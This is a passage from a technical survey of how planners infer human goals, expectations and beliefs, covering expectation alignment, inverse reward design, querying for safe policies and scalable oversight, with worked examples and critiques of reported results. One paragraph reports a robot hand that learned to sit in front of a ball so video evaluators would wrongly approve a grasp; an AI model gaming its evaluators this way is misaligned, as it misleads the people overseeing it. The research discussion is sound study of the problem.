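| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 0 of 5 | 6.4 of 7, 2.6 of 3, 5.9 of 7, 3.8 of 4, 7.3 of 8 |
| Driverlog (drivers and trucks) | 4 of 5 | 14.1 of 23 |
| Elevator | 3 of 5 | 14 of 25, 6.7 of 24 |
| Logistics (moving packages) | 2 of 5 | 10.8 of 12, 9.8 of 12, 10.3 of 12 |
| Rover (planetary exploration) | 4 of 5 | 29.3 of 55 |

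In 13 of the 25 problems, the robot could reach everything in the expected state and asked nothing. In the other 12, it asked roughly 63% of the possible questions overall. Across all 25 problems, about 85% of the saving came from checking for a plan that needs no questions, and the other 15% came from the questioning itself. The method took under five seconds on each problem without questions and about 35 seconds on the slowest problem with them.

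Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest that the method does best when the expected state contains many fluents, since it reduced queries least in Blocksworld, where there were at most eight fluents to ask about. Size can't be the whole explanation, because two Logistics problems with 13 possible queries needed none, while three with 12 needed about ten each. Contradictions in the expected state may matter more. In Blocksworld, picking up a block normally means it is no longer where it was. If the human's model lacks that effect, the person expects the block to be in two places at once. No plan can achieve this, so the robot has to ask.

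It is also unclear how much the order of the questions helped. In the tea example, the algorithm averaged 4.2 queries over ten runs, with a maximum of 8, although the published formula should put the ladder question first and make further questions unnecessary. One possible explanation is that the program used the scores as probabilities without scaling them down. The ladder would then have a probability of 1, so every question would have a value of 1 and the order would be random. With eight possible questions, the robot would need 4.5 on average to reach the ladder, which is close to the reported 4.2.

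The Rover problem with 55 possible queries shows a similar pattern. If one fluent was blocking the plan, a random order would take 28 queries on average, and the algorithm took 29.3. Its count varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 11.9. With several blocking fluents, a random order would take longer, so the algorithm may have done better than chance. On one Elevator problem, the algorithm needed only 6.7 of 24 queries, well below the 12.5 for a random order even with a single blocking fluent. Mechergui and Sreedharan compared the algorithm only with asking about everything. A comparison with random order would have separated the benefit of choosing questions well from the benefit of stopping early.

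The test was favourable in other ways. The simulated people were always too optimistic, because deleting preconditions and delete effects makes actions look easier and less disruptive than they are. None of them had forgotten an action that the robot could take, as the tea drinker forgot the old tin. Each stated goal lacked only one fluent, so nearly every fluent the robot could ask about was one the person didn't want. The intended goal came from a competition problem that the robot could solve in its own model, so the test never covered cases where the robot must report that the person wants something impossible.

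### Things the person wants to avoid

Mechergui and Sreedharan describe a plan that achieves everything in the expected state as guaranteed to satisfy the intended goal. But suppose the robot knocks over and breaks a vase while reaching for the good leaves. The final state still contains *tea made* and *good tea*, and nothing in the goal rules out the broken vase. As Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) explain in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, a classical state lists only true fluents. The owner expected the vase to stay intact, but the expected state represents this only by leaving out *vase broken*, and a goal made up of true fluents can't require a fluent to be absent.

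Mechergui and Sreedharan solve this by adding a second fluent that is the negation of one the person might want to avoid. For example, *vase intact* would be true exactly when *vase broken* is false. The owner's goal can then include *vase intact*, and the robot can ask about it like any other fluent. The technique is standard, and *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (2011) shows that treating a fact and its negation as separate fluents does not change plan length.

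It is hard to decide which fluents need twins. If someone adds them only for the side effects they can foresee, the robot will miss the ones nobody thought of. The safe choice is to give every fluent a twin, but the expected state then contains one member of every pair and so describes the world completely. To act without asking, the robot would have to achieve exactly that state.

With the twins, the expected state in the small version of the tea example grows from three fluents to seven: *ladder climbed*, *tea made*, *good tea*, *water not hot*, *no old leaves in hand*, *no good leaves in hand* and *arm not extended*. The number of possible questions rises from two to six. The robot can no longer make good tea as soon as the owner says that the ladder doesn't matter. It also has to ask about its arm, which is still extended after it fetches the good leaves, because it has no action for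 retracting it.

The same change could reduce the number of problems that needed no queries, which was 13. It could not increase that number, because any state that exactly matches the expected state also contains everything the robot had to achieve before. A problem would still need no queries if the person's plan worked in the robot's model and led to the expected state. If the robot had to use another plan, and its final state differed in any way, even one the person would never notice, the problem would need at least one query. Mechergui and Sreedharan do not report a test with negated twins, or how many of the 13 problems were of each kind.

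The number of possible questions would also grow, to the total number of fluents minus those in the stated goal. For a rough sense of scale, the problems that Sikes and Sreedharan later generated averaged 60 fluents in Blocksworld and 194 in Rover. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's test, the robot could have asked at most 8 questions in Blocksworld and 69 in Rover.

The best-looking test result therefore depends partly on leaving out side effects. A robot with few twins rarely needs to ask, but it may break something. Giving every fluent a twin prevents the robot from causing an unexpected change without permission, but it may then have to ask about many harmless changes.

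A softer approach is to discourage side effects without forbidding them. Klassen and McIlraith, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, point out that some side effects occur in every plan for a goal, and treat avoiding them as a soft goal. In the later paper, Klassen and colleagues define a "fluent-preserving" plan as one that achieves the stated goal with the fewest changes not mentioned in the goal. Without a model of what the person expects, a planner following this rule chooses the wrong tea for the tea drinker. It prefers the old leaves, which involve no side effects, to the good leaves, which involve two, because *good tea* counts as a side effect along with *arm extended*.

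The robot could instead count differences from the state that the owner expects. The old-leaf and good-leaf plans each differ from that state in two ways. The ladder is unclimbed in both, the tea isn't good in the old-leaf plan, and the arm is extended in the good-leaf plan. Counting alone can't show which plan is better, so someone has to tell the robot that the leaves matter more than the arm. A planner could use the count to choose a few promising plans, and then ask only about the differences between them.

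Another option may be to change the kitchen. In *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2026) measure the difference between the state a robot reaches and the state the person expected, and look for a minimal set of changes to the environment that would reduce it. If someone moved the good leaves to a low shelf, the robot could make good tea without extending its arm, and the only remaining difference would be that it hadn't climbed the ladder.

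## How can a planner recover expectations from a reward function?

A robot can simulate a plan that a person describes, even one that is impossible to carry out, but a reward function gives it only numbers, and it has to work out what behaviour the person expected those numbers to produce. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed an early way to do this. The robot treats the written reward function as evidence about the true one, and interprets it in the environment that the person who wrote it had in mind.

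"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer called Alice who wants a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet only dirt and grass, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then meets lava, which she never considered. If it takes her reward function literally, it may drive straight in. But a function that also penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's lava-free test ground, so the missing penalty is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

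### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind, M̃:

P(r̃ | r\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · V(r̃, r\*))

Here r̃ is the written reward function, r\* is the true one, and V(r̃, r\*) is the total true reward that the designer expects a robot pursuing r̃ to collect in M̃. This is noisy rationality with reward functions as the options. Bayes' rule then gives

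P(r\* | r̃, M̃) ∝ P(r\*) · exp(β · V(r̃, r\*)) / Z(r\*)

where Z(r\*) adds up exp(β · V) over every reward function the designer could have written. Each term requires solving a separate planning problem, so the exact sum is usually out of reach. One approximation uses a sample of reward functions. Another treats the written function as if the designer had demonstrated the resulting behaviour β times.

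Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice's test ground has two routes to the target, four steps over dirt or two steps over grass, and that each step is normally worth −1 to her. She writes a reward function that sends the robot over the dirt, and the only other one she considered would have sent it over the grass. If she minds grass, so that each step on it is worth −3 instead, the dirt route is worth −4 to her and the grass route −6. If she doesn't mind it, they are worth −4 and −2. At β = 1, she would write the function that favours dirt 88% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. A robot that started with even odds is now 88% sure that she minds grass. Its beliefs about lava don't change, because neither route crosses lava.

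The robot still has to decide how to plan under that uncertainty. Suppose it considers three equally likely values for crossing a lava cell: −10, 0 and 10. On the new ground, a two-step shortcut crosses one lava cell, and the route around it takes six steps over dirt.

| Route | Average value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut over lava | −2 | −12 |
| Way round | −6 | −6 |

A robot that maximises the average reward across the possible reward functions takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the same as planning with a single average reward function, which throws away the uncertainty the robot has just worked out. Their robot plans for the worst case instead and goes round, but it would also go round a pot of gold if Alice had never mentioned gold.

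Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on simulated maps in which 5% of the cells were lava. A robot using the method avoided lava much more reliably than one that took the reward function literally. In a harder version, the robot had no label for lava, only 50 numerical readings for each cell. It avoided lava well when the designer's reward function used those readings directly, but did worse when the function relied on a classifier trained to recognise only dirt, grass and the target. The designers were also simulated, and their errors followed a simple random model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors, such as a designer's false belief about the robot, to future work.

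*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects the written reward by asking people to compare the behaviour the reward produces with that of a reference policy.

### A locked kitchen door

In Alice's case, M̃ is an accurate picture of the wrong place. The formula would also accept an inaccurate picture of the right place, such as the human's model of the planner. Consider a robot in a house with six rooms:

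| Study | Dining room |
|---|---|
| **Hall** | **Kitchen** |
| **Nursery** | **Pantry** |

The robot starts in the hall and can wait or move to a neighbouring room, up, down or sideways. Its owner wants it in the kitchen and writes a reward of 1 for each step it spends there, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The owner also wants it to stay out of the nursery, where a baby is asleep, but doesn't mention this because they believe the door between the hall and the kitchen is open, which would give the robot no reason to go in. The door is actually locked, so the robot has to go round through either the study and dining room or the nursery and pantry.

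In the owner's model, the reward function sends the robot straight to the kitchen. A robot using inverse reward design can infer from this that the owner values the kitchen, but it learns nothing about the other four rooms. If any of them might be as bad as lava, a robot that plans for the worst case stays in the hall. Its uncertainty is justified, but it needs a way to find out which detour is harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the main way to do this would be to ask the designer follow-up questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) added them.

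Mechergui and Sreedharan also use questions, but their expectation-alignment algorithm recovers the person's expectations instead of a true reward function. It handles expectations that the robot will visit a state at least once (a wanted state) or never visit it (a forbidden state). It assumes that the planner knows the person's model and that the person checked their reward function against every policy that is optimal in that model.

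If the person checked them all, then no optimal policy in the human's model visits a forbidden state, and every one of them visits all the wanted states. This gives the planner two lists:

- states that no optimal policy visits, which may be forbidden
- states that every optimal policy visits, which may be wanted.

Each list contains every state of its kind, usually including many that the person doesn't care about. A state that only some optimal policies visit is on neither list.

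People reward steps towards a solution as well as the outcomes they want, and they leave some states out of the reward function, so the planner can't assume that high-reward states are wanted and low-reward ones are forbidden. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) extends Mechergui and Sreedharan's framework to subgoals that people don't mention.

### Finding the two lists

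The planner builds both lists with linear programs over occupancy frequencies. It first finds V\*, the highest total reward available in the human's model. To test whether state *i* may be forbidden, it then looks for the optimal policy that visits *i* the most:

maximise Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a) + α · x(i)

subject to

- x(s) = start(s) + γ · Σ x(s′, a′) · Tᴴ(s′, a′, s) for every state *s*
- Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a) = V\*

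Here x(s, a) is the occupancy of taking action *a* in state *s*, and x(s) is its sum over all actions. The value of start(s) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for the others, Tᴴ gives the effects of actions in the human's model, and α is any positive number. The first constraint links each state's occupancy to the flow into it. The second constraint allows only optimal policies, so the first part of the objective is fixed at V\* and only x(i) is left to maximise. If the maximum x(i) is 0, no optimal policy visits state *i*, and it goes on the list of possibly forbidden states.

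To test whether state *i* may be wanted, the planner keeps both constraints, drops the α term and adds x(i) = 0. If the program now has no solution, every optimal policy visits the state, so the planner adds it to the list of possibly wanted states.

In the owner's model of the house, the robot reaches the kitchen after one step and stays there, for a total reward of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. A policy that goes through the nursery and pantry arrives two steps later and earns 7.29, so it isn't optimal. No optimal policy enters any of the four rooms other than the hall and kitchen, so all four are possibly forbidden. Every optimal policy visits the hall and the kitchen, so both are possibly wanted. These two lists include the owner's real expectations, to visit the kitchen and avoid the nursery, but also four rooms that don't matter to the owner.

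### Finding what to ask

The planner now switches to its own model and looks for a policy that visits every possibly wanted state and avoids every possibly forbidden one. Such a policy may not exist, so the program lets it break these requirements at a price. Each listed state *s* gets a slack variable d(s), which measures how far the policy falls short:

minimise Σ d(s)

subject to

- the same flow rule, with the planner's own transition function
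- x(s) − d(s) = 0 for every possibly forbidden state
- x(s) + d(s) ≥ ε for every possibly wanted state
- all x and d at least 0.

The second-to-last constraint corrects the one Mechergui and Sreedharan print, which has 0 in place of ε. Since neither x nor d can be negative, the printed constraint always holds, even if the robot never visits a wanted state. In the house, the robot could sit in the hall forever with a total slack of 0, and the algorithm would accept this policy without asking anything. Their test robots did ask questions, so their code probably used a stricter constraint. They evidently meant a small positive ε, and the constraint they add once a user confirms that a state is wanted needs the same change. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, use this kind of bound in a similar program and set it to 0.1 in their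 experiments.

With ε = 0.1, these are three of the robot's options in the house:

| Policy | Slack from possibly forbidden rooms | Slack from the kitchen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Go round at once | 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 | 0 | 1.71 |
| Wait in the hall, leaving with a probability of 0.14% at each step, then go round | 0.023 | 0 | 0.023 |

The strange third policy has the lowest possible total slack. It gives the kitchen an occupancy of exactly 0.1 and spends as little discounted time as it can in the rooms on the way. At this stage, the planner uses the policy only to decide what to ask. The policy might break an expectation in any state with positive slack, so the planner asks about each one: "Do I need to avoid this state?" or "Do I need to visit this state?" The planner turns the confirmed expectations into hard constraints, drops the states that don't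 matter, and solves the program again. It stops when the total slack is 0, or when the program has no solution, in which case it reports that it can't meet the person's expectations.

Both detours have the same slack, so the solver's choice between them is arbitrary. If it picks the study and dining room, the owner says that neither is off limits, and the robot has an acceptable policy after two questions without learning about the baby. If it picks the nursery and pantry, the owner rules out the nursery, and the robot also has to ask about the study and dining room, for a total of four questions. The question about the pantry is wasted, because the pantry doesn't matter once the nursery is forbidden.

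The program minimises discounted time in doubtful states, not the number of questions. Suppose two equally long routes lead to a goal. One crosses a doubtful cell at step 1, which adds 0.9 to the slack. The other crosses doubtful cells at steps 8 and 9, which together add 0.82. If the robot sets out at once, the second route has less slack but needs two questions instead of one.

The final policy has a more serious problem. Once the owner has cleared the study and dining room, the robot can go to the kitchen at once or first wait in the hall for an average of 720 steps, and both policies have a total slack of 0. Both meet the expectation that the robot will visit the kitchen, since this requires only an occupancy above zero. The planner needs another rule to choose between them, such as maximising the robot's time in the kitchen.

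### What the lists leave out

The lists depend only on which policies are optimal, so much of what a person writes in the reward function doesn't affect them. Suppose the owner had included a penalty of 100 for entering the nursery. The best policy in the owner's model would still be to go straight to the kitchen, so the lists would be the same, and the robot might still ask whether it should avoid the nursery. The penalty also has no effect in inverse reward design, because it doesn't change behaviour in the environment the owner had in mind. A planner could at least use the penalty to break the tie between the two detours.

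The lists can also be wrong if the person overlooked an optimal policy. Suppose the owner knows that the kitchen door is locked and assumes that the robot will go through the study. Going through the nursery is just as quick, so some optimal policies use that route. The planner concludes that the nursery can't be forbidden, so the robot may go in without asking and wake the baby.

Mechergui and Sreedharan describe an extension for people who are only noisily rational. The planner considers every policy good enough that the person might have had it in mind. A state may now be forbidden if at least one of these policies avoids it, and may be wanted if at least one visits it. In the house with the known locked door, this protects against the owner's oversight by making the nursery possibly forbidden again. But it also makes all four detour rooms both possibly forbidden and possibly wanted. No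 policy can both visit a room and avoid it, so the robot has to ask extra questions about all four.

### Five kinds of grid

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the original algorithm on five kinds of grid world, each in four sizes, with simulated people who had mistaken models. In Walkway, the person didn't know about a movable walkway that made some cells easy for the robot to reach. In Obstacles, Puddle and Maze, the person could be wrong about where the obstacles, difficult terrain or open paths were. In Four Rooms, the person could believe that the robot wasn't allowed to use certain doors. The person always wanted the robot to reach a goal cell and avoid some randomly chosen cells. A program answered the questions truthfully.

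These are the average results for the largest grid of each kind:

| Domain | Grid | Questions asked | Time | Expectations violated by modified inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.25 | 139 seconds | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.75 | 135 seconds | 6 |
| Four Rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.44 | 225 seconds | 1 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.44 | 133 seconds | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 seconds | 1.42 |

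The highest average was 14.25 questions, on a grid with 121 cells. Larger grids didn't always need more questions. In Puddle, the average was 3 on the smallest grid and 2.44 on the largest, probably because the robot needs to ask only about doubtful cells that are in its way.

Mechergui and Sreedharan say that they used five random versions of each grid, but at least some of their averages must cover a different number of runs. An average of five whole numbers must be a multiple of 0.2, and one of the reported averages is 14.25.

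The algorithm's policies are guaranteed to violate no expectations if the human's model is right and the answers are true. This test was set up so that both conditions held, so the number of questions and the comparison with the two rival methods are more informative than the absence of violations.

### How fair were the comparisons?

One rival method, minimax-regret querying, solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. Zhang, Durfee and Singh designed it for a robot that may ask its user only one question, about *k* features of the world (*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, 2018). The robot treats every feature as off limits until the user permits changing it. It asks the question with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most the robot could lose by asking that question instead of the best alternative.

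To calculate this, the robot needs the best policy for each combination of features that might be off limits. Each relevant feature can double the number of combinations. In Zhang, Durfee and Singh's original tests, the ten unknown features were carpets that the robot might dirty on a 6 × 6 grid. Mechergui and Sreedharan set every feature to unknown. If each cell counts as a feature, even a 4 × 4 grid has up to 65,536 combinations.

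The method also assumes that the robot already has a safe policy and wants a better one, whereas Mechergui and Sreedharan's robot is looking for any acceptable policy. Zhang, Durfee and Singh addressed that second problem in their 2020 paper, and their newer method would have been a closer comparison. It asks about one feature at a time, choosing questions that are likely either to show that a route is acceptable or to prove that every route is blocked. In one example, two routes share a feature that has a 50% chance of being acceptable to change, and each also needs a feature of its own with a 60% chance. Asking about the shared feature first takes 1.7 questions on average, while starting with the feature most likely to be acceptable takes 2.24. They tested the method on grids of up to 10 × 10 with 40 carpets. In the house, asking about one room at a time would avoid the wasted question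 about the pantry.

The other competing method, modified inverse reward design, finished in under a second but violated roughly one to six expectations on average. It differed greatly from the original method because Mechergui and Sreedharan skipped the computationally intensive step of inferring a probability for each possible reward function. They gave the robot the two lists, assigned a high reward to every possibly wanted state and a negative one to every possibly forbidden state, and had it maximise the total. This produces a single reward function with no uncertainty, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had warned against when they designed the original method, in which the robot planned for the worst case.

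The house example shows how this baseline can fail. With a reward of 1 for the hall and the kitchen and −1 for the other rooms, staying in the hall is worth 10, while going round to the kitchen is worth 1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 6.58. The starting state is always on the list of possibly wanted states and earns as much as the goal, so the robot never leaves the hall.

The baseline also couldn't ask questions, while the expectation-alignment algorithm received a true answer to every question it asked. Without those answers, no method could reliably tell the nursery from the study. The violations therefore show that asking helps, but not that recovering expectations works better than inferring a reward function. Testing the second claim would require a version of inverse reward design that uses the human's model as M̃, keeps its uncertainty and can ask the same number of questions.

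## What happens when the planner's model of the person is wrong?

The algorithms for recovering goals and expectations need an accurate model of what the person believes, and one error in that model can make them fail. In the house with the locked kitchen door, the planner asks before entering the nursery because its model correctly shows that the owner thinks the kitchen door is open. If the model wrongly showed that the owner knew about the lock, the planner would treat the nursery as an acceptable way round and might go in without asking.

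A cautious planner could build its lists from both versions of the owner's model and ask about any room that is doubtful in either. It would then ask about the nursery whichever version was right, but an owner who does know about the lock may have to answer unnecessary questions.

### Planning for many possible beliefs

*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, a 2025 preprint that appeared at the 2026 AAAI conference, extends this idea to things a person wants to happen on the way to a goal. In its example, a tourist asks a robot guide for a route to an art museum. The tourist wants to see the city centre but doesn't mention it, because they don't know about the metro and think every route goes through the centre. Some roads are closed, so the robot plans to take the metro and could miss the centre altogether.

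A bottleneck is a state that every route to the goal must pass through. An implicit subgoal is a bottleneck in the person's model that the person also wants to visit. It may not be a bottleneck in the robot's model, and then the robot has to include it deliberately.

The robot doesn't know the tourist's model, only a set of candidates. These all have the same states, actions, start and goal, but differ in what the actions do. The set can be infinite, since a probability can take any value between 0 and 1. But whether a state is a bottleneck depends only on which moves are possible, not on how likely they are. The robot can therefore replace each chance outcome with a separate action that always produces that outcome. If the number of states is finite, so is the number of these simplified models.

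To test whether a state is a bottleneck in one of the models, the robot gives the goal a small reward and the state a larger penalty. If the best policy still has a positive value, some route reaches the goal without passing through the state, so it isn't a bottleneck. The robot collects the bottlenecks from all the models as its list of possible subgoals.

A finite set of candidate models can still be enormous. The house with six rooms has 36 possible moves from a room to itself or another room, which give about 69 billion combinations of possible moves. A robot that allowed for all of them would also learn nothing, because every room is a bottleneck in at least one combination. The paper calls its assumption about candidate models weak because the set may contain every possible model, but the method narrows down the subgoals only if someone has already narrowed down the person's possible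 beliefs. Its experiments used at most 20 models.

The robot then has to choose its questions. Suppose the tourist might believe either that the only way to the museum is over the bridge and through the centre, or that it is by ferry from the port. The possible subgoals are the bridge, the centre and the port. In fact the bridge is closed, and the robot has time to pass through the centre or the port, but not both. It stops asking once it can achieve everything the tourist might still want, or knows that they want something impossible. If each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, as *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* assumes, the average number of questions is:

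| Strategy | Average number of questions |
|---|---|
| Ask about the bridge first | 1.75 |
| Ask about the centre first | 2.25 |
| Ask about everything | 3 |

Asking about the bridge first works best because a yes ends the search and the robot would have to ask about it eventually. The paper proves that, in general, an optimal strategy can begin with the bottlenecks that the robot can't reach at all. To order the remaining questions, the robot solves a separate MDP in which every question carries a heavy penalty.

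The method pools the bottlenecks from all the models and doesn't use the answers to rule models out. For example, a tourist who wants to see the centre because it lies on the only route they know can't also be counting on the ferry, but the robot may still ask about the port.

On 8 × 8 grids, the strategy averaged 3.2 questions in three of the four kinds of environment, while asking about every possible subgoal took 11.6. In the fourth, Four Rooms, both took 3.2. The robot took more than five minutes to compute which subgoals it could achieve together. The paper reports three runs per setting, but three whole numbers can't average 3.2, so these figures probably combine several settings. A program answered the questions, and the strategy wasn't compared with asking in a random order.

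The 2026 version adds a study with 54 people. Each was given a task, such as visiting a museum and passing the port on the way, and watched two robots. One asked about every possible location or action, which meant 22 questions in the museum task and five in an office task. The other asked a single question. When asked which robot they would buy, 37 of the 54 chose the one that asked less. The study did not test whether the method could discover participants' own wishes.

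The study also casts doubt on the method's assumption that people answer every question correctly. Only 68% of participants' responses matched the best way to carry out the task, and almost everyone answered the questions about loading coffee beans incorrectly. The paper treats these errors as a sign of how much people's models differ from the robot's. They may also mean that a robot relying on people's answers would often pursue the wrong subgoals.

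### Learning what someone believes from what they do

If a planner already knows what a person is trying to do, it can also try to infer from their actions what they actually believe. When someone who wants to move a robot up keeps pressing "left", they probably think that "left" moves it up.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this into an algorithm. They assume noisy rationality, with the probability of choosing action *a* in state *s* proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where

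Q(s, a) = expected value of [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ], with the next state s′ drawn from Tᴴ

Here R is the reward, V(s′) is the value of continuing from the next state, and Tᴴ is what the person believes their actions do. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, usually assumes that Tᴴ is correct and solves for R. Reddy and colleagues first give people tasks with a known R and solve for Tᴴ. They then hold Tᴴ fixed to infer what the person wants in new tasks.

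If the training data show someone heading for only one target, anything they did is consistent with a belief that every action leads straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several training tasks with different targets. They also tested a restriction that treats each mistake as a confusion between one available action and another, which keeps the effects the person is assumed to expect close to the real ones.

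In a simulated 7 × 7 grid, researchers scrambled the user's buttons. Inverse reinforcement learning failed to learn what the user wanted when it assumed the user's beliefs were correct, but recovered accurate rewards when it used a learned estimate of those beliefs. A rival method that tried to learn beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the researchers' method.

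In another experiment, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game where players fire engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The algorithm found that their play would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. An assistant then used this slower model to infer where the player meant each key press to take the spacecraft, and chose the action that would bring it closest to that point in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

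This is good evidence that the model was useful, but weaker evidence that it described what the players believed. Someone who understands the game perfectly but reacts slowly might also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that people know the real rules but plan with simpler ones because planning is hard. The difference may not matter for the assistant, but it would matter for a planner designed to correct the person's beliefs, because explaining gravity to someone with slow reactions wouldn't help.

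Tasks with known rewards aren't always available. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, try to learn beliefs and rewards together from people's ratings of a robot. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck on hardwood floors, so it cleans every room except the living room, which has one. The owner gives it a low rating because they don't know about this limitation. A system that assumes the owner understands the robot will conclude that they dislike behaviour that was sensible.

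Gong and Zhang assume that a person forms an expectation of what the robot will do and rates its behaviour by how well it matches. The predicted rating is the highest possible rating multiplied by the geometric mean of the probabilities the person would have given the robot's actions. If these are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 and the top rating is 5, the prediction is about 2.2. Their algorithm starts with a probability distribution over possible rewards and another over possible beliefs, and adjusts both to fit the ratings.

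The researchers tested the method on simulated users who were mistaken about which of the robot's controls did what, and on people whose beliefs the researchers influenced by changing a coffee robot's appearance. The method recovered preferences better than methods that assumed people's beliefs were correct, which sometimes inferred the opposite of what people wanted.

A larger experiment supports the idea that beliefs about a machine's environment affect people's feedback. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) had 211 people help an elf plan routes to a cookie past holes in the ground. They told some participants the ground was stable and others it was slippery near the holes. Everyone had the same aim, and nobody saw the elf move, so participants couldn't correct their beliefs by watching. The instructions changed how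 dangerous people thought the ground was, and this changed their feedback. The effect appeared whether people chose between two routes, corrected a route or interrupted the elf's plan.

A system that ignored the participants' beliefs might conclude that those who avoided the edges liked long walks. The participants were mostly students at one university, and the researchers supplied the beliefs, so the experiment doesn't show how often people are mistaken about real machines. It also didn't test whether an algorithm could infer the beliefs from the feedback.

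### What an evaluator thinks they saw

People can also be wrong about what a machine has already done. In one case, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, so the system learned to put it there. This is an early example of the problem of supervising AI systems whose behaviour people can't fully evaluate, known as scalable oversight.

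In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose interpreting feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator thought had happened. For example, if the planner knows that the evaluator believed it had grasped a ball, their approval is evidence that they value grasping the ball.

Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its features, such as "the ball is in the hand", each with a number for how strongly it is present. They then distinguish two totals:

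- actual value = sum of (actual strength of each feature × how much the person values it)
- rating = sum of (strength the person believes each feature has × how much they value it)

The planner knows the ratings and both sets of strengths, and solves for the values. Here is a simplified version of one of their examples, with invented ratings, in which someone evaluates computer programs:

| Program | Actual features | Features the evaluator believes it has | Rating |
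|---|---|---|---|
| A | works | works | 3 |
| B | works, simple | works, simple | 4 |
| C | works, security flaw | works | 3 |
| D | works, security flaw | works, security flaw | −2 |

Suppose the planner sees only the first three ratings. If it assumes that the evaluator noticed the flaw in C, it will conclude that flaws don't matter to the evaluator, since A and C have the same rating. If it correctly assumes that the evaluator missed the flaw, it can infer that working is worth 3 and simplicity 1, but it learns nothing about flaws, because any value for a flaw, positive or negative, fits the ratings equally well.

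Lang and Forré use the term "ambiguity" for what the ratings leave undecided. To find it, the planner checks whether any change to the person's values would leave all the ratings the same but change the actual value of some possible behaviour. If none would, the belief model is complete, and the ratings determine the value of every possible behaviour.

Adding program D makes the model complete, because D's rating shows that a flaw is worth −5. The evaluator's mistake about C then does no harm. A planner that ignored the mistake would have two programs with the same features rated 3 and −2, and might treat the difference as noise. If it averaged the two, it would value a flaw at −2.5.

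In general, a model is complete if the actual features of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of the features that the evaluator believed they saw. Prior knowledge can make up for missing examples. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, the planner has to learn which stories a child enjoys. If it is told in advance that children like scary stories exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, it needs only three ratings to find the values of four features.

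All this requires the planner to know which features the evaluator has in mind and when the evaluator missed something. Lang and Forré consider this unrealistic, so they also define a covering model, which may use different features but can reproduce every combination of ratings and actual values that the evaluator's true model allows. If a covering model is also complete, it gives the right answer even though the planner never learns the evaluator's true features.

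The drawback of covering is that a more flexible model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one. Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from the internal representations of large AI models, which may already contain the concepts that people use. Their paper is theoretical, and they leave this for others to test. Checking that a model covers the evaluator's beliefs would also be hard when nobody can list them.

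### One action, several explanations

Even with plenty of data, it is hard to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann describe this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Suppose someone always takes the red tin, which holds the old leaves. They may want old leaves and choose well, want good leaves and always choose badly, or not care about leaves and take the red tin out of habit.

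Any behaviour can be explained in the same three ways. The person may be perfectly maximising some reward function, perfectly minimising the opposite one, or acting without any influence from a constant one. Watching for longer doesn't rule any of them out, because each fits everything the person does.

Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour doesn't solve the problem either. A realistic explanation has to describe both what the person wants and the particular ways they go wrong. The explanation that they want to do exactly what they do has no mistakes to describe, so a preference for simplicity doesn't rule it out.

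A person's goal is harder to infer from their actions when they may hold false beliefs. In the earlier example of swapped leaves, a robot that thought the person was as likely to be mistaken as correct learned nothing about their goal from seeing them take the red tin. Gong and Zhang's simulated users raise the same difficulty. Someone who wants the robot in the top-left corner, but has up and down reversed, will mostly favour the same moves as someone with correct beliefs who wants it in the bottom-left corner. Their preferences differ only near the top and bottom edges, where one of them would expect a wall to block the move. An algorithm can use such clues, but it has to assume that the person plans sensibly given what they believe.

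One response is to learn people's biases from many tasks. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested this on simulated people with various biases and concluded that learning biases this way is difficult without prior knowledge of how people choose. Reddy and colleagues supply that knowledge by giving the algorithm the reward in the training tasks.

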